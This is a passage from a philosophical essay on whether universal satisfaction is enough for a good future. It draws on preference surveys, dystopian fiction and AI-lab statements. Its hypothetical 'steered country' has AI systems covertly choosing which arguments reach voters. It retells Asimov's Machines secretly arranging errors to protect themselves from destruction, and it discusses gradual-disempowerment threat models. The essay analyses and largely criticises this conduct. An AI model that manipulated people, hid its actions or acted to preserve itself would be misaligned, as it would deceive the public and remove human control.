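In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) compared 126 aspects of life. Respondents rated each aspect of their own lives from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes, such as having their traditions honoured a little more or having a slightly happier family. The researchers assumed that people choose the option worth more to them, based on how many points it adds and how much they value each point. The main estimates come from 896 online workers in the United States, who together made more than half a million choices, according to the researchers' revised summary.

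Parents valued a point on "your children's health" about 67 times as much as a point on the average aspect, and a point of satisfaction with their own lives only about twice as much. The ratio between the two is more than thirty to one, but no choice involved a change of more than eight points, so it doesn't show that a parent would give up thirty points of her own satisfaction for one point of her child's health. According to slides by Benjamin and colleagues, the next most valued aspects were the health of a partner, the health of parents and siblings, and having the most important people in one's life still alive.

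These answers bear on truth, although the survey didn't ask about it. The mother in the earlier example is satisfied because she doesn't know that her son is dead. If she resembles the parents in the survey, her satisfaction is not the main thing she wants. Those parents put a child's health far above their own satisfaction, even when everything else was supposed to stay the same. They seem to want the child to be well, not just to believe that the child is well.

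This is less clearly evidence against the sufficiency claim, because someone could say that although the mother has lost what she cared about most, the harm fell on her son and her own life is still going well. The parents' other wishes fit the claim fairly well. The fifth most valued aspect was "your children being able to live happy lives", and a society in which everyone is satisfied would largely fulfil that wish.

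The respondents were more likely than typical Americans to have a degree and less likely to be rich. Also, few people would like to admit that they care more about status than about their children. The researchers asked which aspects people might exaggerate or play down to look good, and the answers explained about 15% of the differences in value.

All of the studies so far measure how much people value a little more of one good compared with a little more of another, a limitation that a better sample would not fix. People may give up some happiness for some control over their lives and still think that a completely happy life with no control would be good. To contradict the sufficiency claim, they would have to say that such a life would not be good.

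### How much happiness people want

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, came closer to the extreme case by asking people to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem, each on a scale from 0 to 100. On the happiness scale, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", which is roughly what Mond tries to provide. In the first of two studies, with 2,392 people in nine regions, fewer than one in ten chose 100 for happiness, while more than a third chose perfect health.

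People's preference for less than complete happiness is weak evidence that they reject the World State, because they were almost as moderate about everything else. Their ideals mostly fell between 70 and 80, including for freedom. If stopping short of complete happiness showed that happiness is not enough, stopping short of complete freedom would show the same about freedom. Picking 80 also doesn't mean that someone thinks 100 would be bad. Respondents may also have stayed close to what they knew. When asked how long they would like to live if they could have eternal youth, they gave a median answer of 120 years.

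The study doesn't show why people want some sadness. They may want to be able to grieve when a friend dies, which would be a reason to object to soma. Or they may think happiness is impossible without some sadness for contrast. In that case they want the sadness for the sake of happiness, and their answers don't count against the claim that satisfaction is enough for a good future.

Ideals varied between cultures. Hornsey and his co-authors expected more modest ideals in what they call holistic cultures, where Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism has been the main influence, because these traditions treat good and bad experiences as linked. In their second study, of 5,650 people in 27 countries, the average ideal was about 72 in the holistic cultures (China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) and about 78 elsewhere. People in the holistic cultures also wanted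 shorter lives, an answer they gave in years, which suggests that the gap doesn't just come from a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian but mainly Muslim and Christian, had some of the highest ideals.

These results make it harder to blame the dislike of easy contentment on the Protestant work ethic. If that ethic were the cause, people in Japan and China should want more happiness than Americans do, but they want less. The test is indirect, though, because wanting only moderate happiness for oneself is different from disapproving of a society full of happy people.

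### Calling somebody else happy

In experiments by Jonathan Phillips, Joshua Knobe and colleagues, participants read about a woman who feels good and is satisfied with her life. Her feelings are the same in every version, but her life is morally good in some and morally bad in others. People are less willing to call her happy when her life is morally bad. *True Happiness*, a 2017 paper by the researchers, reports the effect even among academics who study happiness. It also reports that the effect was not due to participants doubting that she really felt so good.

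So readers who say that the residents of the World State aren't truly happy may be making a moral judgement about those lives in psychological terms, without denying that the residents feel pleasure and approve of their lives. The Savage's complaint about "false, lying happiness" could be one such judgement. A survey question about a "happier life as a whole" may therefore pick up some moral opinions along with expectations about feelings.

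The finding may show that ordinary people already think a good life takes more than good feelings, since they won't apply even the word "happy" to the feelings alone. It may instead show that they let moral disapproval affect their judgment of how well someone's life is going for her. A cheerful thief may deserve no admiration and still be doing very well for himself. Lenina, by contrast, does nothing she considers wicked. Participants who won't call a selfish woman happy might use the word for one whom the authorities have controlled or deceived, because she is not to blame.

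### What people want for everyone

The most direct evidence on freedom and truth comes from Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*. In December 2011 they asked about 4,600 American adults to choose between pairs of options that differed in a few aspects of well-being. In some questions the options affected the respondent's own life. In others, respondents voted for one of two national policies that affected everybody. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight respondents gave each aspect. The table gives the ranks of some of the 108 aspects that appeared in both kinds of question.

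| Aspect | Rank when choosing for oneself | Rank when voting for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of oneself and one's family (or of people and their families) | 1 | 3 |
| Health | 3 | 6 |
| Financial security | 6 | 8 |
| Having many options and the freedom to choose among them | 9 | 1 |
| Avoiding deception | 23 | 5 |
| Being treated with dignity | 26 | 11 |
| Being able to pursue one's dreams | 36 | 14 |

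Freedom and honesty mattered more when people voted on policies for everyone than when they chose for themselves. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power, which appeared only in the policy questions, outweighed every other aspect in the table. "How happy you feel" ranked 39th among personal aspects, although satisfaction with life ranked 11th.

Benjamin and his co-authors suggest that people want more freedom for strangers than for themselves because voters who widen other people's choices don't have to decide what is best for them. This is sensible when voters don't know what strangers want, but it values freedom as a means of getting people what suits them, so the reason disappears if a thought experiment stipulates that everyone is already satisfied. Respondents may also have been thinking of bad governments, which a thought experiment can rule out too. Their votes would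 count against the claim that satisfaction is enough only if they thought that a government wrongs even contented people by deceiving or controlling them. The survey doesn't distinguish these motives. Under the survey's instructions, the options differed only in the aspects listed, but it is hard to imagine a nation becoming freer without also imagining it becoming happier or safer.

The averages also combine groups that disagreed a good deal. In the policy questions, women ranked people being good and moral first, while men ranked it 35th. In the personal questions, people over 45 ranked the freedom to choose fifth, while younger people ranked it 35th. The sample came from an online panel and did not represent the country.

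There is less comparable evidence from other countries. Hornsey's respondents also gave their ideal levels of freedom, morality, creativity and six other things for their own societies. Overall, holistic and other cultures did not differ reliably, although in the second study people outside the holistic cultures wanted more freedom and creativity. The researchers didn't ask about the ideal level of happiness in a society, so their results can't show whether people would accept less freedom for more happiness.

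*Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes the utopias of ordinary people in Australia, China, the UK and the US. Most participants converged on four visions, which the researchers call Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. Each vision appeared in more than one country, though its popularity varied. None of the names refers to how people feel. That might mean that people care about more than feelings, or that each group expects its own kind of society to be the happiest and didn't think this needed saying.

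Karnofsky's respondents were mostly on the political left, but conservatives also think about ideal societies, according to *Utopianism and Politics* (Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025), which analysed seven datasets from the United States and Australia. In the United States, such thinking was somewhat more common at both ends of the political spectrum than in the middle.

To test directly whether satisfaction is enough for a good future, researchers could describe a society in which everyone is satisfied and will remain so, and vary only whether the residents govern themselves and know the truth. Each participant would see one randomly assigned version and say whether they would move there, whether a typical resident has a good life, and whether it is a good society. These three judgements are very hard to tell apart in the existing studies.

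### Letting AI decide

People's willingness to hand decisions to AI also indicates how much they value self-determination. *Why (not) use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 197 people online. About half considered AI systems that would do a human job, and the rest considered systems that would help with their own health. Each person said whether each system should be developed and whether they would use it. On average, 84% of answers favoured developing the health systems, against 59% for the systems that would replace workers.

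The job closest to public power was that of the official who interviews people and decides whether they qualify for government support. Of the 100 people who considered it, 58 thought somebody should develop an AI to do this, and 61 said they would use it. Approval was higher for an AI that gave technical support (83) and lower for an AI lawyer (52) or primary school teacher (38).

People who opposed an AI system tended to say that it would be wrong in itself for a machine to do the job, and they less often argued from costs and benefits. This is relevant to contented societies because an objection of principle doesn't go away when the results are good. But some participants also said that AI lacks empathy, and if the job is teaching, that could be an objection to the results.

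The percentages are rough because there were so few participants, and the question was narrower than it may seem. An AI that assesses claims has real power over the claimants, but a legislature still decides what they are entitled to, and voters can still complain to their representatives. The survey also asked about one system at a time, so a person could consistently approve of every system and still object to a society in which AI did all of these jobs at once.

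## Should these reactions guide judgement of a pleasant future steered by AI?

A society in which AI did all of these jobs could come about without anyone voting for it. Suppose that in a future democracy, AI systems draft the bills and forecast their effects, and ministers nearly always accept the drafts because earlier ones turned out well. Judges and company boards approve AI-drafted rulings and plans in the same way. Elections take place on time and officials count the votes honestly. But AI systems also choose which news and arguments reach each voter, and whichever party wins carries out much the same programme. No law has changed who is in charge, and hardly anybody has noticed that elected politicians no longer make a difference.

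When a town in this country votes on where to build a hospital, the systems have already calculated the best site. They show residents the arguments most likely to persuade them, and 70% vote for that site. The hospital is excellent, and the residents are proud of having chosen well.

People in the steered country are healthy and well educated. They fall in love, bring up children, argue about football and play in orchestras, and they approve of how things are. In this hypothetical case, their satisfaction will also last, and nobody is secretly miserable. If satisfaction is enough for a good future, then this country has a good future.

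The table sets the steered country beside Huxley's World State and Forster's underground world.

| | World State | The Machine | Steered country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies and abilities | Stunted in most people | Feeble | Healthy and capable |
| Castes | Five, fixed before birth | None | None |
| Source of contentment | Conditioning and soma | Habit and worship | Good conditions, with some management of opinion |
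| Love and family | Abolished | Reduced to short calls | Ordinary |
| Art and research | Suppressed | Second-hand ideas | Flourishing |
| Dissent | Exile | Homelessness | Legal, but it changes nothing |
| Who governs | Ten Controllers | A committee in name, the Machine in practice | Politicians in name, AI systems in practice |
| What people know about this | Who rules them | Little; they have forgotten who built the Machine | They believe they govern themselves |
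| If the system failed | Riots when the soma stops | Everyone in the city dies | Hardship, depending on who still knows how to run things |

The steered country lacks most of what readers hate in *Brave New World*. Nobody has starved embryos of oxygen or sorted people into castes, and nobody needs a drug to get through the evening. Its people have not lost their loves and longings, so Kass's complaint would not apply. Someone who rejects it because it would be "like *Brave New World*" is relying on disgust at a society that differs from it in almost every way that could have caused that disgust.

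Forster's story is a closer match, because his Central Committee also governs only in name. But his people are weak, irritable and doomed, and readers may be reacting to that.

Three objections still apply after the comparison: people don't know who governs them, they have lost much of their self-determination, and they depend on systems they couldn't replace.

Ignorance is a stronger objection here than it was to Huxley's London. Lenina knows that the Controllers run the world, whereas the hospital voters are wrong about something they care about and take pride in. The Americans who gave so much weight to avoiding deception when they voted on national policy would presumably mind this. Telling people the truth would remove their ignorance and show whether their satisfaction depended on it.

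Residents of the AI-steered country can still marry, change jobs or move abroad, so the self-determination they lose is mostly political. Voters today can remove a government together, even though a single vote hardly ever changes anything. In the steered country, even a landslide doesn't change policy.

Dependence matters mainly because systems can fail or change, and after a generation few officials may remember how to write a budget without help. If the steering were certain to stay benign, this objection would lose most of its force, as the fear of bad Planners does in *Walden Two*. Nobody can guarantee that outside an imaginary case, so unease could be a sensible response to a real proposal for AI steering and still be a mistaken verdict on the imaginary one.

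### Stories in which computers rule

The closest fiction to the steered country is "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). Four Machines, one for each region, plan the world economy, and famine and war are over. Officials keep their posts. The vice-co-ordinator for the East admits that his is largely a sinecure because the Machine does all the work, but his colleague in the Tropics calls the Machine a labour-saving device that people could do without.

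Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors that should be impossible. A canal in Mexico is two months late, and a steel company has produced too much. No engineer can check the Machines, because each came from ten rounds of using one artificial brain to design a more complicated one. When Byerley puts the steel figures to a Machine, it answers that "the matter admits of no explanation". He suspects that the Society for Humanity, whose members are powerful men who resent taking orders from Machines, is ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society.

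Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on robot behaviour, tells him he is mistaken and that the Machines arranged the errors themselves. They must not let humanity come to harm, and they calculate that their own destruction would do the most harm. So they made each error just large enough to remove some member of the Society from his position. They conceal this because knowing it might make people unhappy and hurt their pride. For all she knows, the Machines are leading humanity back to farming or into a caste society.

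Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies, "It never had any, really", because people were always at the mercy of economic forces, climate and war. He calls this horrible, and she says that perhaps it is wonderful. (In an earlier story in the book, a political opponent accuses Byerley of being a robot, and Calvin thinks it may be true.)

Asimov leaves out the drugs and shocks of the older novels, and his two characters still disagree, so those features can't be the only source of such disputes. But Calvin's argument from history, that people never had control anyway, is weak. The Machines adjust to counter each attempt to resist them, which a drought doesn't do when people dig a well. People also had some control before the Machines, since they ended plagues and rewrote constitutions.

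More seriously, Calvin's theory would excuse any failure. If a canal is late, the theory implies that the Machine had a reason. A Machine that was slowly going wrong would look the same to Byerley as one that was working, and he could not ask it. Calvin can be calm because Asimov's robots are built so that they cannot knowingly harm people. Without that guarantee, her advice would be to trust a system because nobody can check it.

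The story also has a victim whom readers could easily miss. Francisco Villafranca, the canal's engineer, insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. Nobody believed him, and he resigned. If Calvin is right, he was probably telling the truth, and the steering, though gentle, ruined his reputation. Because people are generally satisfied, nobody has a reason to look into it.

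In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots take over openly. Small and black, they arrive in an American town with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They cook, drive and build better than anyone, and they forbid whatever might cause an injury, until people have nothing left to do. They perform brain surgery on those who remain unhappy. Their inventor tries to destroy them, and after they operate on him, he is delighted with them. The main character, Underhill, is afraid of being next, so he assures the robots that he is perfectly happy.

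Readers who recoil from Williamson's town are responding to misery and compulsory surgery, so their reaction is weak evidence about a satisfied society. The ending is more useful as a warning about relying on what people report, because any survey the robots carried out would count Underhill's statement as approval. In a real country steered by AI, the AI systems would probably measure how satisfied people were, and someone would have to make sure people could safely say they were dissatisfied.

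Ira Levin's novel *This Perfect Day* (1970) raises doubt about who is steering. A computer called UniComp assigns everyone a job, a home and a spouse, and monthly injections keep people docile and kind. The hero, Chip, escapes and comes back to destroy the computer. Underground, he finds human programmers who live in luxury, direct UniComp and recruit rebels clever enough to reach them. The drugs and the early deaths that UniComp arranges are confounding features as obvious as Huxley's. But Chip's discovery also applies to the steered country. If a few people who own or train the AI systems set the systems' aims, the country has secret human rulers, and an objection to rule by machines would not address that.

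### Would it be a catastrophe?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, Bostrom's co-author on the reversal test, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen without anybody dying. One example is an "unrecoverable dystopia", which may be a world that nobody wants but nobody can change, or one that a small group forces on the rest. Ord also includes the "desired dystopia", which most people want even though it falls far short of what they could have had. His examples include a world that locks in one fundamentalist religion and a world that never recognises some serious injustice.

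The steered country could be a desired dystopia, since its people like it and might never leave it. But Ord's category doesn't settle whether it is one. That depends on how far the country falls short, and people who think only satisfaction matters will judge the shortfall differently from people who also value truth or self-determination. Ord does give a reason to care about permanence. A poor arrangement is a setback if people can revise it, but if it is permanent, it could deprive every later generation of something better.

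He also shows that a future can be good and still be a catastrophe in his sense, if it achieves only a small part of what was possible. This is compatible with the claim that satisfaction is enough for a good future.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over the work, they need people less, and those that keep slower humans in charge lose out to competitors. Changes in one area then spread to others. For example, companies that grow rich on AI labour can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made culture can make those laws seem natural. Kulveit and his co-authors think the result could be an irreversible loss of human influence, which they call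 an existential catastrophe.

Their argument mostly casts doubt on the stipulation that people stay satisfied. If nobody in power needs the residents anymore, it is unclear what would keep the hospitals good. Someone who cares only about satisfaction should take this concern as seriously as anyone else. But the argument does not show that anything would be wrong with the steered country if it did stay pleasant.

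In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook assumes that a highly capable AI acts in humanity's best interests, and argues that people would still suffer an existential loss. He compares their position to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them well. Once the AI reliably chooses better than people do, anyone who insists on choosing for themselves gets a worse result, so more and more people let the AI choose for them. They then lose the skills they no longer use, including critical thinking and caring for others, which makes it even less sensible to let them decide.

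The comparison is helpful partly because the two cases differ in oversight. A court appoints a conservator, hears complaints and can end the arrangement, but if AI systems also draft the court's rulings, humanity has nobody independent to complain to. Krook's account of lost skills also explains how dependence could grow in a society where nothing goes wrong. But this is a forecast, and people might keep up skills they enjoy, as they kept playing chess after computers beat the world champion.

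Krook uses the example of the "happy slave" to support the claim that autonomy matters so much. Defenders of slavery in the American South said enslaved people were the happiest in the world. Krook answers by citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy, and that the loss of autonomy is a harm for which "no reward can adequately compensate".

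Douglass's testimony shows that the slaveholders were wrong about how enslaved people felt. Slavery involved hidden misery, as well as whippings and the sale of children, so it can't show that a society of satisfied people is bad. Someone who says that satisfied people would not be "truly" happy may only be making a moral judgement, as in the experiments by Phillips and Knobe. The example of slavery supports a narrower conclusion, that nobody should rely on what those in control say about the contentment of the people they control.

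### The case for accepting it

A hedonist can make a strong case for the steered country. Its people live long and enjoy their lives. The hospital voters are wrong about who chose the site, but they will never feel any loss from this, and patients recover faster there than they would have at a worse site. People who govern themselves also start wars, elect fools and leave diseases uncured. Anyone who refuses the steered country has to accept that people will suffer and die so that later generations can make their own mistakes, and the hedonist might ask whether they would explain this to a sick child's parents.

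This is Mond's argument without the castes, and the Savage's reply doesn't answer it, because he spoke only about his own life. The hedonist's argument is weakest in assuming that the cures require letting AI steer. A country could use AI to find drugs and plan hospitals while people still made its decisions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach, with reforms that favour tool-like systems which enhance people's autonomy over systems that act on their own. If such tools could deliver most of the benefits, people would gain much less by giving up control.

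In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would have left to do if technology could solve every practical problem. Machines would do all the useful work, and even shopping or parenting might go better without human effort. He thinks some forms of purpose would be lost, but much could remain. People could have intense pleasure and experiences of beauty and truth. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. They could also honour traditions or keep promises that only they can keep.

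If Bostrom is right that being unnecessary doesn't ruin a life, one common reason for disliking the steered country disappears. But a golfer knows that the goal is artificial, while the hospital voters think their decision settled something and might feel cheated if they learned it was a kind of game. Bostrom's solved world also doesn't require deceiving people or denying them a say in what the machines do, so his argument supports a future of leisure better than one in which AI rules in secret.

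In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher who has worked closely with Ord, argues that people should care about how good the future is as well as whether humanity survives. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would achieve on average only 10% of the value it could have. The risk of extinction then accounts for an expected loss of 2% of the possible value (a 20% chance of losing a future worth 10%), while falling short accounts for 72% (an 80% chance of missing the other 90%), which is 36 times as much.

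MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" whose people are free, rich, peaceful and very happy, and argue that a single moral mistake could make even this society miss most of the value it could have achieved. It might, for example, mistreat digital minds or leave almost all of space empty when it could have held flourishing lives. Their conclusion depends on disputed views about how value adds up. Someone who thinks a world of a few billion happy people is about as good as any larger one can reject that conclusion.

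Even some hedonists have a reason to reject the steered country. A hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible for as many beings as possible would see one contented nation as a tiny fraction of what could exist, and would count it as an enormous loss if its people were too comfortable to look further. The AI systems steering the country may also have feelings. If they suffer, then not everyone is satisfied, and the claim that satisfaction is enough does not support the country.

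### What the laboratories say

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has rejected in writing the kind of rule that Calvin admires. Its Model Spec publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values on which the October 2026 version is based, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

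Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose". This comes close to describing Asimov's Machines. OpenAI says such a model undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. The model may point out overlooked consequences and help people reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In the hospital vote, a model following this guidance could tell residents which site it thought best and why, but it could not choose their arguments for them to get the result it had calculated.

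Other OpenAI documents take a similar position. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not as one for its models to pursue autonomously. The "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) include a commitment not to let anyone use the models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that these principles are unchanged in the 2026 version.

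These rules govern how a model behaves towards the people who use it, and AI could come to steer a country without any model breaking them. For example, every minister could ask AI systems for honest advice, find it excellent and follow it, without any system privately deciding anything. After thirty years, the ministers might approve whatever they receive, and only the AI systems would know how to write a budget. The Model Spec addresses the secret steering in "The Evitable Conflict" much better than the gradual dependence that Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

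In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It also says that giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back calls for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid such decisions now wherever possible. The reflection test is hard to apply to a whole society. The hospital voters might well endorse their reliance on AI if somebody explained it to them, but the AI systems would have helped form the views behind that endorsement.

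On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders made their commitment more general. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want to preserve individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control. Constantin also notes that they leave open questions such as where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, and what would happen to one that didn't.

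Altman told The New York Times that people in Silicon Valley increasingly contemplate or even advocate handing control to AI, which he called a terrible idea (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). He said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. Earlier that month, he had written that the need for people to keep control should ultimately constrain AI progress (Free Press Journal, *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future*, 2026).

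The AI laboratories' promises that people will stay in charge are poor evidence about whether satisfaction is enough. The companies have good commercial reasons to make them. Someone who thinks satisfaction is enough could also make the same promises, because losing control of an untested superintelligence might leave nobody satisfied. The promises are relevant to the practical question of whether people will still be able to change course after they have thought about it.

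### Deciding before anyone knows the answer

A society may have to choose between accepting AI steering and keeping control while its members still disagree about whether satisfaction is enough. Suppose we score the outcomes out of 100, using invented numbers. Accepting steering scores 100 if satisfaction is enough and 20 if it isn't, because people would then be happy but lack something essential. Keeping control scores 70 either way, because people would be freer but sicker and more often at war.

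If p is the probability that satisfaction suffices, accepting has an expected value of 100p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 80p. This exceeds the value of refusing, 70, only when p is above 62.5%. Someone who thinks satisfaction is only slightly more likely than not to suffice should therefore refuse. At 70% confidence, accepting has an expected value of 76 and is the better choice.

But the society might first find out whether satisfaction is enough, losing 5 points to delay and effort. It would then accept steering if satisfaction was enough and keep control if it wasn't. At 70% confidence that satisfaction is enough, this option is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 − 5 = 86 points, 10 more than accepting steering at once.

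| Confidence that satisfaction suffices | Accept now | Keep control | Settle the question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 70 | 68 |
| 50% | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 70% | 76 | 70 | 86 |
| 95% | 96 | 70 | 93.5 |

Settling the question first is best for anyone whose confidence is between about 17% and 90%. This assumes that the inquiry always finds the right answer, which is optimistic, since philosophers have argued about pleasure since ancient Greece. At 70% confidence, an inquiry that was right 80% of the time would be worth 78.8, only a little more than accepting at once. If it was right less than about 72% of the time, accepting at once would be better.

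Accepting steering now and settling the question later would bring the benefits sooner, but it works only if people keep asking the question. Contented people feel no problem that would prompt them to ask, and if Krook is right, they may be losing the skills they would need. The systems that chose the arguments in the hospital vote would also choose them in this debate. Suppose a society that had wrongly accepted steering had only a 10% chance of ever reopening the question and taking back control. At 70% confidence, accepting first would then be worth 77.5, even with nothing deducted for the later inquiry, compared with 86 for settling the question beforehand.

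Contented people can stay curious. Helmholtz did while living in comfort, and people with more leisure might do more philosophy. A country could also make it harder to stop asking whether such a future is good by passing a law that requires a review every twenty years and by training people to run the government without AI. Either measure would help only if the review could still change something.

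An inquiry into what makes a future good would take much longer than the AI laboratories' present pauses. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company is trying to improve safety and security, which may take weeks or months.

A reader's revulsion affects this calculation by changing p. If someone who is 70% confident sees a careful reader recoil from the steered country itself, the weaker likelihoods used earlier would lower that confidence to about 67%, and accepting would still be better than keeping control. The stronger likelihoods would lower it to about 44%, and keeping control would be better. Revulsion at Huxley's London should change p much less, because that society has confounding features.

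The scores matter as much as the probabilities. Krook thinks no reward can make up for lost autonomy, so he might replace the 20 with −1,000, and accepting would win only above 97% confidence. An enthusiast for bliss could replace the 100 with 10,000, and accepting would win above 0.5%. Each can get the answer they want by choosing an extreme enough number, because there is no neutral scale for weighing a hedonist's gain against a loss of freedom. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord discuss this difficulty at length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

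With more moderate changes, a society could make the opposite mistake and refuse a good future. If wars and epidemics are so likely that keeping control is worth only 40, accepting is better than refusing whenever the society is more than 25% confident that satisfaction suffices. A society that was 50% confident and refused out of disgust would give up 20 points on average, and 60 if satisfaction did suffice. Settling the question first would still be best if the delay reduced its value by 5 points, to 65. If the delay reduced it by 15 because people were dying in the meantime, settling the question first would be worth 55, while accepting at once would be worth 60.

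AI that leaves decisions to people, however, could strengthen the case for keeping control. If it raised the value of keeping control to 90, accepting steering would be the better choice only above 87.5% confidence.
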